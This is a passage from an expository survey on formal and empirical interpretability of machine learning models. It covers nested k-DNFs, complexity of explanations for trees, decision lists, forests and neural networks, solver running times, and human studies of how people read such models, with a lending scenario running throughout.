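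Cooper and colleagues prove that a yes/no classifier meets the condition exactly when two DNF formulas with at most $k$ conditions per combination exist, one for acceptance and one for rejection. Such a classifier also needs few explanations in total. Every explanation for acceptance must contradict every explanation for rejection, since otherwise some applicant would satisfy both. Any one explanation for rejection uses at most $k$ features, so at least a share $1/k$ of the acceptance explanations contradict it on the same feature. Fixing that feature and repeating the argument, for $k$ rounds in all, leaves at least a share $1/k^k$ of the acceptance explanations. Only one explanation can remain at that point, because all its features are fixed. At most $k^k$ explanations are therefore needed for acceptance, and the same holds for rejection. For $k=3$ the total is at most 54, however many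 features and applicants there are.

To find interpretable models other than trees, Cooper and colleagues introduce *nested $k$-DNFs*. These start from a grid of conditions with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Each combination in the formula takes some number of conditions from the left end of each row, with at most $k$ in total. The scorecard fits this form with $k=3$ (the third column is unused, so it can hold anything):

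| First | Second |
|---|---|
| savings | income |
| guarantor | income |
| existing customer | income |

Each of the three rows gives a pair of conditions, such as "savings and income". The first conditions of the three rows give a fourth combination, "savings, guarantor and existing customer". These four combinations make up the scorecard's rule.

Rejections also have short reasons in this form. Naming failed conditions that together block every combination is enough to explain a rejection. If two of these conditions are in the same row, the one further right is unnecessary, because any combination that includes it also includes the other. An explanation therefore needs at most one failed condition per row, or at most $k$ in total.

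Cooper and colleagues compared nested $k$-DNFs with depth-$k$ trees on 11 datasets for $k$ from 2 to 6, and described their accuracy as comparable overall. On a diabetes dataset with $k=5$, the DNFs reached 79.7 per cent and the trees 77.6. But on some datasets the trees became much more accurate than the DNFs as $k$ grew. With $k=6$, the trees reached 99 per cent on a banknote dataset, while the DNFs stayed near 90. The DNFs generally had fewer than half as many combinations as the trees had leaves, although a tree's leaves cover both outputs and a DNF's combinations cover only one. Cooper and colleagues used a simple training method, so a better one might narrow the gap in accuracy.

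Unlike c-interpretability, this definition depends only on the function, not on how it is represented. A huge neural network whose output depends on only three features is interpretable at $k=3$, even if nobody can identify those features. The definition also excludes the class of all decision trees, since their depth has no limit. Every member of an interpretable family must be equivalent to a DNF formula whose total length stays below some constant, so such a family can't use more and more features as problems grow.

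### Imitation by a small tree

All the definitions so far apply to the model's exact behaviour. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask instead whether a shallow tree can imitate a target function $c$ closely. They fix a class $\mathcal H$ of simple tests that the tree may use, such as single features or straight-line boundaries. For a distribution $P$ of inputs, the tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with $c$. The target is

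- *approximable* if, for every distribution and every $\varepsilon>0$, some finite tree has an error of at most $\varepsilon$
- *interpretable* if, in addition, there is a function $f$ such that depth $f(\varepsilon)$ is enough for every distribution once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, where "small enough" may depend on the distribution
- *uniformly interpretable* if depth $f(\varepsilon)$ is enough for every distribution and every $\varepsilon$.

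Suppose $\mathcal H$ has finite VC dimension, meaning that its tests can label only a limited number of points in every possible way. The main theorem then leaves only three cases. Either $c$ is not approximable, or it is approximable but not interpretable, or a single constant depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy. There are no intermediate grades in which the necessary depth grows slowly for some targets and quickly for others. If the VC dimension is infinite, the third case has a weaker bound, with depth growing at most like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

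Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a disc in the plane. If the tree may use only vertical boundaries, it can't distinguish a point inside the disc from a point outside it directly above, so the disc isn't approximable. If the boundaries may be at any angle, the disc is approximable, but the tree needs more boundaries the closer the data lie to the disc's edge, and no function of $\varepsilon$ bounds the number. If no data fall within a fixed margin outside the disc, a polygon fits in the gap, and a tree that checks the polygon's sides makes no errors.

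The proof considers two cases. In the first, trees of some fixed depth $d$ can do slightly better than guessing on every distribution, with an error of at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. A result from game theory then implies that for any finite set of inputs, there is a weighted mixture of such trees whose majority vote is correct on every input in the set. The majority vote stays correct for a suitable sample of trees from the mixture, and the size of this sample doesn't depend on the inputs. Chaining the sampled trees together gives one tree of constant depth. In the second case, no fixed depth works, so for each depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth achieves this error. Any proposed bound $f$ then fails on a mixture of these distributions.

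Of the definitions here, only this one measures how much accuracy someone loses by replacing a model with a simple one. Bressan and colleagues leave aside the work of finding the tree. The theorem also doesn't help much with a fixed set of $n$ yes/no features. A tree of depth $n$ can represent any function of them exactly, so every function falls into the third case, and the important difference is whether the constant is closer to 5 or to 1,000.

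### A decision list and a very deep tree

Suppose a lender rejects anyone who has at least one of 1,000 disqualifying features. A decision tree for this policy is a single chain of 1,000 tests, in which any yes leads to rejection. A decision list for it has 1,000 rules that each reject on one condition, followed by a final rule that accepts. The tree and the list are almost the same text, but they belong to different classes.

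| Definition | All decision lists | The 1,000-test tree |
|---|---|---|
| c-interpretability | tie with neural networks on minimum change, checking a sufficient reason and counting | in a class that ranks above networks on all four queries |
| Nine queries | none | all nine |
| FOIL with "there is" only | not tractable | tractable |
| ExplAIner | no guarantee | a fixed number of SAT calls per query |
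| Short explanations | no constant length is enough | one decision needs 1,000 features |
| Imitation by a small tree | depth $m$ for a list of $m$ rules, if whole rules count as tests | up to depth 1,000, with single features as tests |

The first four verdicts apply to whole classes of models, so the lender's rule does well when written as a tree and badly when written as a list. Lists are hard in general because each of their rules may combine several conditions, which lets them represent formulas. If each rule has only one condition, a program can quickly turn the list into a tree, and lists become as easy as this tree. So a poor verdict on a class may not apply to the particular list an auditor is examining.

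The tree does badly in the last two verdicts because it is deep. An accepted applicant has only one sufficient reason, the absence of all 1,000 features. Imitating the tree with a shallower one may not help either. Suppose half the applicants have none of the features and the other half have exactly one, chosen at random. A tree that tests $d$ features wrongly accepts a share $1-d/1000$ of those it should reject, so its error is $\tfrac12(1-d/1000)$, and reaching 5 per cent takes 900 tests. If each feature were instead present half the time, independently of the others, a tree that rejects everyone without testing any features would almost never be wrong.

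Trees of depth at most $k$, for a small fixed $k$, do well on every row of the table. Even minimum sufficient reasons become tractable, because a program can try all sets of at most $k$ features. Decision lists with few, short rules also do well. If a list has at most $m$ rules with at most $r$ conditions each, the conditions of the rule that applies and one failed condition from each earlier rule are enough to explain any decision, and they involve at most $r+m-1$ features. So the definitions disagree only about large models. But limiting depth can reduce accuracy. On the tic-tac-toe dataset that Cooper and colleagues used, trees of depth 2 classified 68 per cent of the test positions correctly, compared with 92 per cent for trees of depth 6.

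## What worst-case hardness leaves out

Finding a minimum change is NP-complete for neural networks as a class, but a lender has one network of a fixed size, for which the problem may be much easier than in the worst case.

### A small perceptron and an enormous tree

Complexity results measure running time relative to the size of the model, and a function with a small representation in one class may have only enormous ones in another. Consider the majority function, which accepts applicants who have more than half of $n$ features, where $n$ is odd. A perceptron represents it with $n$ equal weights:

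$$x_1+\dots+x_n\ge\tfrac{n+1}{2}.$$

A decision tree for the same rule needs at least $2^{(n+1)/2}$ leaves. A path can end in acceptance only after $(n+1)/2$ features have tested present, because otherwise the applicant might lack all the untested ones. Likewise, a path can end in rejection only after $(n+1)/2$ features have tested absent. Every path therefore has at least $(n+1)/2$ tests. Each test halves the number of inputs that continue along the path, so each leaf receives at most a fraction $2^{-(n+1)/2}$ of all inputs. These fractions add up to 1, so there must be at least $2^{(n+1)/2}$ leaves.

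For 41 features this bound is $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million leaves, but the true number is much larger. The features are interchangeable, so the order of the tests doesn't affect the number of leaves, and every tree without superfluous tests has exactly $\binom{n+1}{(n+1)/2}$ of them. That is 6 for three features and about 538 billion for 41. An FBDD is much smaller because its branches can merge. It needs one node for each pair of running counts (features present so far, features absent so far), which comes to $21\times 21=441$ nodes.

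Checking a sufficient reason is easy for trees because it takes a single pass, but on this tree that pass would take about nine minutes at a billion leaves a second, assuming the tree could be stored. Counting completions is #P-complete for perceptrons in general, but this perceptron has small weights, so a program can count them using a knapsack table with fewer than a thousand entries. Even for a neural network, a hard query can take little compute if the model is small. With 20 features, a program can find the minimum change by running the network on all $2^{20}$ inputs, or about a million runs.

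If the smallest tree equivalent to the lender's network is exponentially larger than the network, the lender gains nothing from a theorem that ranks trees above networks. Truth tables are the extreme case of this effect. In practice, a lender would train a smaller tree instead of one with 538 billion leaves. The smaller tree would compute a different function, so the lender would get wrong decisions instead of long running times.

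### Which parts of a model have to stay small

Even among models of the same class and size, some are easier to explain than others. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024; expanded second version, November 2025), Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues used parameterised complexity to find out which properties of a model affect this difficulty. They cover decision trees, decision lists and *decision sets*, which are unordered collections of rules such as "accept anyone who meets at least one of these conditions, and reject everyone else". With four kinds of explanation and several parameters, there are 2,304 combinations to classify.

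The table shows some of their results for single models. "Yes" means the query is fixed-parameter tractable when the quantity in the first column is the parameter. Minimum change for trees is missing because it takes polynomial time anyway.

| What stays small | Minimum sufficient reason, tree | Minimum sufficient reason, decision set or list | Minimum change, decision set or list |
|---|---|---|---|
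| Size of the explanation | no | no | no |
| Number of leaves with one of the two outputs (trees) or number of rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the rules | – | no | no |
| Length of the rules and size of the explanation | – | no | yes |

Even short explanations can be hard to find. For a decision tree, a program can try every set of at most $k$ features and check each set in one pass. With 100 features, there are a manageable 161,700 sets of three, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard when the parameter is $k$, so there is presumably no algorithm whose running time is a function of $k$ times a fixed polynomial in the input size. For decision sets and lists, it is coNP-hard to tell whether the empty set of features is a sufficient reason, even if no rule has more than three conditions.

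Having few leaves of one kind does make it easier to find a smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a tree accepts an applicant and has only $r$ rejecting leaves. A set of the applicant's features blocks a path if the path requires the opposite value for at least one of them. The set is a sufficient reason exactly when it blocks every path to a rejecting leaf. A program can go through the features one by one and record, for each group of rejecting leaves, the fewest features that block every path to the group. There are $2^r$ groups, or about a thousand for ten rejecting leaves, however many features the tree uses.

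The corresponding result for decision sets and lists is less useful in practice. It identifies the source of the difficulty, but the algorithm it provides is impractical. The result follows from a general theorem about logical circuits, and the algorithm's running time depends on a measure of the circuit's structure called rank-width. For a list of $m$ rules, the proof bounds rank-width by $3\cdot 2^{3m}$, which is more than three billion for ten rules.

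The method for finding a minimum change when rules are short is much more usable. The program picks a rule with the opposite output and changes whichever of the applicant's features don't satisfy it. If an earlier rule in the list still applies, the program has to change one of the features in that rule, so it tries each in turn. With at most $a$ conditions per rule and at most $k$ changes, this gives at most $a^k$ branches for each target rule, which is 81 for three conditions and four changes.

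Ordyniak and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that decision sets and lists are harder to explain than trees, since their rules look simpler. Part of the reason is again that an equivalent tree can be much larger. For example, suppose a decision set has 20 rules, each of which accepts applicants who have both features in a pair, and no two pairs overlap. The rules reject all $2^{20}$ applicants who have exactly one feature from every pair. No two of these applicants can share a leaf in a tree, because a path to rejection must identify a missing feature in every pair, and any two of them lack different features in at least one pair. The tree therefore needs over a million leaves to replace 20 two-condition rules. As a result, a query that takes time polynomial in the tree's size can still take longer than an exponential search on the rules.

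In a random forest, sufficient reasons are coNP-hard to find even when no tree has more than two tests. The queries become fixed-parameter tractable only when the number of trees is limited as well as their size. Many small trees can be a problem because together they can represent functions such as majority. A forest of 41 trees, each testing one feature, represents the majority function with 82 leaves in all.

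### Solvers for lists and forests

Many exact explainers rely on SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. These solvers can take exponential time, but they often exploit the structure of formulas that come from practical problems. To check a sufficient reason, an explainer writes a formula that is true if some completion gets a different output. The reason is sufficient exactly when the solver proves that the formula can't be satisfied. Trying to drop each feature in turn, with one check per feature, then yields a subset-minimal reason. Finding a minimum reason takes more work. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that it requires a separate optimisation over sets of features.

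Decision lists are a good test because no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal reason for them unless P = NP. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves this and then presents an explainer that works well in practice. The experiment used 360 lists, five trained on each of 72 datasets. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the largest SAT formula had nearly four million clauses. The explainer ran on a laptop with a limit of 30 minutes per list, and it found every subset-minimal reason for every row of every dataset. Some datasets had more than 70,000 such reasons, and finding a single one took negligible time.

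A standard training method produced these lists, and nobody designed them to be difficult. A lender's lists usually arise the same way, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem of what the lender can expect, although it doesn't show that the next list will be equally easy.

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, solvers also scale well for random forests, where the formula encodes the paths of the trees and the majority vote. In boosted trees, each tree contributes a score and the class with the highest total is chosen. The explainer therefore uses an optimising SAT solver to find the values of the unfixed features that most favour a rival class. If even those values don't change the decision, the fixed features are sufficient.

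Listing all the explanations for a forest can still take too long. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026), which uses a related kind of solver, averages only the completed runs for this task, so its results may look better than a typical user's experience. For some models, a SAT solver is slow even at finding a single explanation. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) studied networks whose units send yes/no signals over time and found that the SAT-based method took hours. The paper then also tested a solver that reasons directly about arithmetic.

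### How large a neural network can be

Explainers for neural networks usually answer a weaker query than the one Barceló and colleagues studied. For image classifiers, they typically guarantee the output only if each pixel that the explanation doesn't fix stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its original brightness. This guarantee makes sense for images with slight noise, but it would be of little use to a loan applicant who wants to know whether the decision would be the same without a guarantor.

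Checking this weaker guarantee is still NP-complete for simple ReLU networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that exact verification tools nevertheless handle much larger networks than before, although much of the work on provable explanations still concerns restricted classes such as trees and linear models. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) measured how long their explainer, FaVeX, takes per image on a single graphics processor. The sizes below are for colour images. The convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image.

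| Network | ReLU units | Weights | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 20 | 31,000 | 21 seconds | – |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 100 | 157,000 | 48 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 3-layer convolutional | 24,600 | 218,000 | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 17.2 million | 74 minutes | 109 minutes |

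From the first row to the last, the number of units grows more than ten-thousandfold, while the time for a digit grows about two-hundredfold. This is far slower than exponential growth, but the times understate the difficulty for the convolutional networks because the explainer stops any single check after 60 seconds, leaving some unresolved. For the largest network, the average explanation of a digit fixes 457 of the image's 784 pixels, and the explainer couldn't determine whether 249 of those were needed. These averages come from only three images, and the two convolutional networks were specially trained to be robust, so ordinary networks of the same size may be harder to explain.

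An explainer can also follow the standard definition, under which any pixel it can't resolve stays fixed while it tests the rest. On the largest network, this took over seven hours per photograph and didn't prove any pixel necessary.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit. An exact explainer called VeriX+ took 14 to 185 seconds per image on four small networks, but it consistently ran out of time or memory on a deeper network for CIFAR-10 photographs, which had seven layers and shortcuts between some of them. The paper's own method computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output instead of its exact range. If the bounds rule out a different decision when certain pixels vary, those pixels are safe to drop from the explanation. If the bounds are too loose, the method may keep pixels it could have dropped, so its explanations are sufficient but not provably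 minimal. A single pass dropped only about five of the 1,024 pixels. Repeating it with tighter bounds dropped about 476, after an average of 32 minutes per image.

Better algorithms have reduced these times considerably without changing the problem's complexity class. For the traffic-sign network with two layers of 50 units, a method that tests pixels one at a time took 688 seconds on average. De Palma and colleagues reduced this to 30 seconds, with explanations of the same average size.

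### When a guarantee for every model matters

A defender of the worst-case approach can correctly reply that none of these measurements is a guarantee. If P and NP differ, no program can find minimum changes in polynomial time for every neural network, however well solvers do on the networks researchers have tried. How much this matters depends on who needs the explanation.

An auditor who examines one model that a lender already uses doesn't need a guarantee about all models of its kind. A solver's measured running time on that model is more useful. The auditor can run the solver on the decisions in question and will get an exact answer if it finishes. If it doesn't, the auditor knows that the question remains open.

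Suppose a regulator requires all lenders to tell every rejected applicant, within a day of the decision, the minimum change that would have led to approval. The regulator can't test models that lenders have yet to train, and a lender that retrains its model every month can't rely on last month's running times. If the lender uses a decision tree, a single pass through the tree finds the minimum change, so the regulator can calculate the longest possible time from the number of nodes. The regulator would still have to cap the size of the tree, because a single pass through 538 billion leaves might miss the deadline. No comparable limit on running time is available for neural networks in general.

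The worst case also matters if a lender has something to hide. The lender could use the construction that turns logical formulas into ReLU networks to build a difficult formula into its model, and an auditor's solver might then never finish. NP-hardness alone doesn't show that difficult formulas are easy to produce. That requires problems that are hard in typical cases, as in cryptography, so formulas that encode breaking a cipher are obvious candidates.

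A regulator could deal with both problems without banning any class of models by making the lender responsible for the explanation. The lender could reject an applicant only after a solver had found the minimum change and proved that no smaller one exists, so a model that was too hard to explain would delay the lender's own business. This wouldn't work where decisions can't wait, as in emergency medicine. A limit that holds for every permitted model is more useful there.

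## Whether people can read explanations off a simple model

People usually argue for decision trees on the grounds that a person can look at one and see why it made a decision, without any software. Complexity results don't settle whether this is true, because they are about how many steps a computer needs, and a task that takes a laptop a millisecond may take a person an hour with pencil and paper. If a regulator requires lenders to use decision trees because a program can explain them quickly, the regulator still needs the program to get the explanations.

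*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) turned the claim about people into a definition. It calls a model *comprehensible* if a person who inspects it by hand can explain its output with a sufficient and irreducible set of features. Such a set is called a subset-minimal sufficient reason, and a program can easily find one for a tree.

### Paths with unnecessary tests

The natural way to explain a tree's decision is to list the tests along the branch that the input follows. This path explanation is always a sufficient reason, but it often includes unnecessary tests. In the scorecard's tree, for example, the path for the applicant $(1,0,0,1)$ includes having no savings and no guarantor, although having the income and being an existing customer are enough for acceptance.

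To find this out from the tree, a reader has to look beyond the applicant's own branch. Of the four leaves that reject, three apply only to applicants without an income and the fourth only to applicants who are not existing customers, so having an income and being an existing customer rules out all four. This is manageable in a tree with eight leaves, but a larger tree may have hundreds of rejecting leaves to check.

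Six of the eight branches in the scorecard's tree contain an unnecessary test, and half of the 16 possible applicants follow one of those branches. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one path tests five features, though two of them are enough to determine the prediction. They confirm this by writing out the eight combinations of the other three features, and doubt that most people would see it by inspecting the tree.

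There is no limit to how redundant a path can be. For any number $m$, some tree has a path that tests $m$ features even though one of them is a sufficient reason. The lender's chain of 1,000 tests, in which any yes leads to rejection, is such a tree. If an applicant's only disqualifying feature is the last one tested, the path explanation is 999 noes and one yes, and the yes alone guarantees the rejection. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because any tree for this policy has to test all 1,000 features before it accepts anyone, so it always rejects some applicant only at the 1,000th test.

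The same example also shows a weakness in the argument. Anyone who looks at the chain can see that one yes is enough for rejection, even though the path explanation is as redundant as it could be. The theorem covers only explanations read off a path, and people may have better ways of reading a tree.

### How much redundancy trained models have

To find out how common redundancy is, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined models trained with standard tools on public datasets. The decision trees came from two learners, ITI and IAI, and the decision lists came from a third, CN2. The IAI trees were limited to a depth of 6 or 8. For each row of each dataset, a SAT-based program took the explanation a person would read off the model and removed features until it couldn't remove any more.

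In the more redundant datasets, the average share of removable features reached about 60 per cent for the IAI trees and about 50 per cent for the decision lists, and the ITI trees were worse than either. A typical dataset would show less redundancy. Results also varied within datasets. Many datasets had at least one row whose explanation contained nothing unnecessary, while some rows had explanations that could lose 80 per cent or more of their features. Each check took a small fraction of a second on a laptop, so a lender could easily shorten every explanation before sending it out.

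Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also looked at a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. They found at least 10 unnecessary tests on one of these paths. They did this by hand because they couldn't get the tree in a form their software could read. This counts somewhat against their conclusion, since it shows that specialists can shorten a long path by inspection, even if they can't be sure they have removed every unnecessary test.

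They conclude that even models considered interpretable need software to explain them. Their measurements show that the paths are redundant, but the study had no participants, so their statements about what an average decision-maker could work out are conjectures.

### Reading a decision list

Decision lists are harder to read correctly because a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Suppose a lender uses this list:

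1. If the applicant has debts and no income, reject.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has savings and a guarantor, accept.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has debts, reject.
4. Otherwise, if the applicant has savings, accept.
5. Otherwise, reject.

Rule 2 accepts an applicant with an income, savings, a guarantor and no debts. Savings and a guarantor aren't sufficient for acceptance, because rule 1 would reject someone who had both but also had debts and no income. A reader could easily miss this and give only the savings and guarantor as the reason.

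Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a procedure that always gives a sufficient reason. The reader takes the conditions of the rule that applied and adds, for each earlier rule with a different output, the first condition that the applicant fails. In this example, the resulting reason is that the applicant has savings, a guarantor and no debts. But the guarantor is unnecessary, because rule 4 would accept an applicant with savings and no debts anyway. To notice this, the reader has to consider the later rules as well as the earlier ones. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture that any fixed procedure people could follow by hand gives redundant explanations for some list.

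"Why not?" questions are harder still. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to an input would change a decision list's output. The proof encodes a logical formula as a decision list, with one rule per clause that rejects inputs making the clause false, and a final rule that accepts everything else. If an input is rejected, some change to it leads to acceptance exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, and deciding that is a version of SAT. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed change by running the list on the changed input. In a decision tree, it is enough to find one leaf with the other output.

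A lender will rarely face the hard form of this question. If the list has ever accepted anyone, the answer is yes, because a rejected applicant could in principle be accepted by having the same features as that person. But applicants usually want to know about a small change, and one accepted case doesn't reveal the smallest change that would work.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev infer from the theorem that people can't realistically be expected to answer "why not?" questions about decision lists. But people often solve small instances of problems that are NP-complete in general, such as Sudoku. Nor does a polynomial-time algorithm for a task guarantee that people can do it. For decision trees, such an algorithm lists every irreducible set of changes that would reverse a decision, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think an average person couldn't manage the bookkeeping. So their own view of what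 people can do doesn't match the boundary between tractable and intractable problems.

A more basic problem with decision sets, whose rules have no order, is that the rules alone may not determine a decision. Two rules with opposite outputs may both apply to an applicant, or no rule may apply. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that rule-based models from well-known toolkits have several known defects, and that the absence of such defects is directly related to how easy explanations are to compute. This finding links ease of computation to the logical quality of a set of rules, but it doesn't show how well people understand the rules.

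### Following the steps or finding a short reason

A defender of decision trees can accept all of these results and reply that a path with redundant tests still gives a logically correct rule, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev agree. The path also shows how the model reached its output, and someone checking the calculation needs every test on it, including those that turned out not to matter. This is close to what Lipton calls simulatability. A model may be good for checking a calculation but bad for finding a short reason, or the reverse.

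Which aim matters depends on the reader. A loan officer who suspects a software error should follow the path. The path may mislead the applicant $(1,0,0,1)$, because it lists having no savings and no guarantor alongside the two features that secured the acceptance. The applicant might conclude that savings would have hurt the application. The short reason avoids this misunderstanding.

How well people can do either task is an empirical question. Most experiments have tested whether they can follow a model's steps.

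### Running small models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression model and a very small neural network. They first calculated the model's output for a given input, then worked out the new output when one feature was changed. For the logistic regression and the network, they filled in worksheets that led them through the arithmetic, with a separate page for each layer of the network.

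| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on each question. On the changed input, participants did not do significantly better with the network than by guessing. They did better with trees than with either of the other models on both questions. They did better with logistic regression than with the network on the second question, but the small difference on the first was not statistically significant.

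This supports the folklore for small models, at least in the formats that Slack and colleagues used. But c-interpretability rates all three classes as equally interpretable here, because both tasks amount to running the model on an input, which takes polynomial time for each class. People found some models harder than others for another reason, perhaps because following a branch takes less arithmetic than adding up weighted features.

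Slack and colleagues tested a possible explanation, the number of operations a computer performs to run the model on the input. In one of their trees, an input that reaches a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one that reaches depth 10 takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count for trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or networks. The counts for logistic regression and networks covered narrow ranges that didn't overlap, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the count from that of the model type.

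Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Nobody saw a tree or a linear model with that many operations. Participants may therefore have failed because the calculations were long, and may have also failed on a tree that took as many operations.

### What makes a set of rules slow to read

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied one type of model, decision sets, and varied its complexity. The rules predicted which meals or medicines would suit various aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each of the six experiments recruited 150 people, who had to predict a recommendation, verify one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong.

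New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, slowed people down the most. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. An extra line added about one second, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no significant effect. Defining each concept separately and then referring to it by name can make the rules more compact, but participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer with these rules than with rules that wrote each concept out in full every time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite.

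None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. The results therefore come from people who could already do the tasks, and others might have made more mistakes as the rules grew. Even these participants were less accurate on the questions about a change than on simple predictions.

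Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider an explanation with nine conditions far easier to understand than one with 19. The experiments with decision sets suggest that a shorter explanation would save a careful reader some time, but they give less evidence that the reader would make fewer mistakes. A line in a decision set is not the same as a test on a path, so these results may not apply to paths.

### Seeing the weights and missing the error

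People may be able to calculate what a model will predict and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, examined this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. Every group saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

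In the first experiment, participants saw an apartment, guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than every other group, including the groups that saw no weights. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. Seeing the weights helped people only when the model had two features, although both models are linear and easy for a computer to evaluate.

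Seeing the weights of the simple model didn't make participants follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The model greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't.

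The third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, didn't find this effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. The weights again made people worse at correcting the error when there was no warning, but with the warning there was no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't.

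Transparency can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by looking at the weights and noticing how much bathrooms added to the model's predicted price. An analyst with time to ask where a model might fail can use its weights in the same way. The participants were members of the public who had to price one apartment after another, which is closer to the position of a busy loan officer.

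### Experiments from 2026

Newer studies have compared formats more directly. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) gave 186 participants one of three models for classifying vehicles that approach a military checkpoint in a simulation. All three models used the same three yes/no features and made the same decisions. The first was a sparse tree that could reach a decision after one, two or three features. The second was a complete tree that always required all three, and the third was a table with a risk for each of the eight combinations.

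| | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trials needed to learn the model | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median total time spent on feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Mean error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Mean score on a surprise memory test | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| Participants with perfect recall | 94% | 79% | 48% |

The sparse tree came first on every measure. Most of the effects are small or medium by the study's own classification, although the abstract calls them large. The clearest differences are in how well people remembered the sparse tree and the table.

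This is the closest thing to an experimental test of path redundancy. The sparse tree classifies any vehicle with several occupants as harmless after one test, while the complete tree applies two more that can't affect the answer. Over the eight combinations, about half the tests on the complete tree's paths are unnecessary, compared with about 8 per cent on the sparse tree's. The complete tree's redundancy is similar to that of the worse datasets Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined. The error rate was 12.6 per cent with the complete tree and 10.1 per cent with the sparse one. But the sparse tree is also smaller, with four leaves instead of eight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shorter paths from the effect of having less to learn.

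The complete tree and the risk table are both effectively truth tables, since they list every combination of feature values. Truth tables rank above decision trees in c-interpretability for minimum sufficient reasons, but people did worse with them here. The tasks did not include finding such reasons, and a model with three features can't test a claim about how computation grows with model size. Still, the result fits the common-sense objection that listing every case is a poor way to explain a rule.

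All three models are equivalent to a shorter rule, "hostile if there is one occupant and at least one other sign of a threat", which some participants found on their own. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table said afterwards that they had used this rule, compared with one user of the sparse tree. So some people can simplify the model they are given, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubted, although these participants were a minority and the model was very small.

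Comparisons between trees and linear models have given mixed results. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 participants predict a neural network's outputs with the help of a linear model, a decision tree or both. The linear model's weights helped most with data on wine quality, where the relationships were close to linear, while the tree's rules helped most with data on mushrooms, where they weren't. Both models only approximated the network, so part of this difference may reflect how well each one fitted the network rather than how well people could read the model.

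In *Rules or Weights?*, participants could use the tree's rules when they were in view but had trouble recalling them. They did not have this trouble with the weights. Keller and colleagues found excellent recall for their sparse tree, but that tree had only three yes/no questions, and participants had practised until they could apply it reliably. The trees in *Rules or Weights?* used numerical thresholds on up to six features. Whether people remember a tree better than a set of weights probably depends on the tree.

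Participants were also less accurate when they had to change one feature to reverse the output than when they predicted an output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud while doing both tasks. To reverse a tree's output, some looked for a threshold to cross near the top of the tree or near a leaf. With a linear model, some calculated backwards from the total, while others picked a feature that seemed influential. None of these shortcuts is a systematic search for the smallest change.

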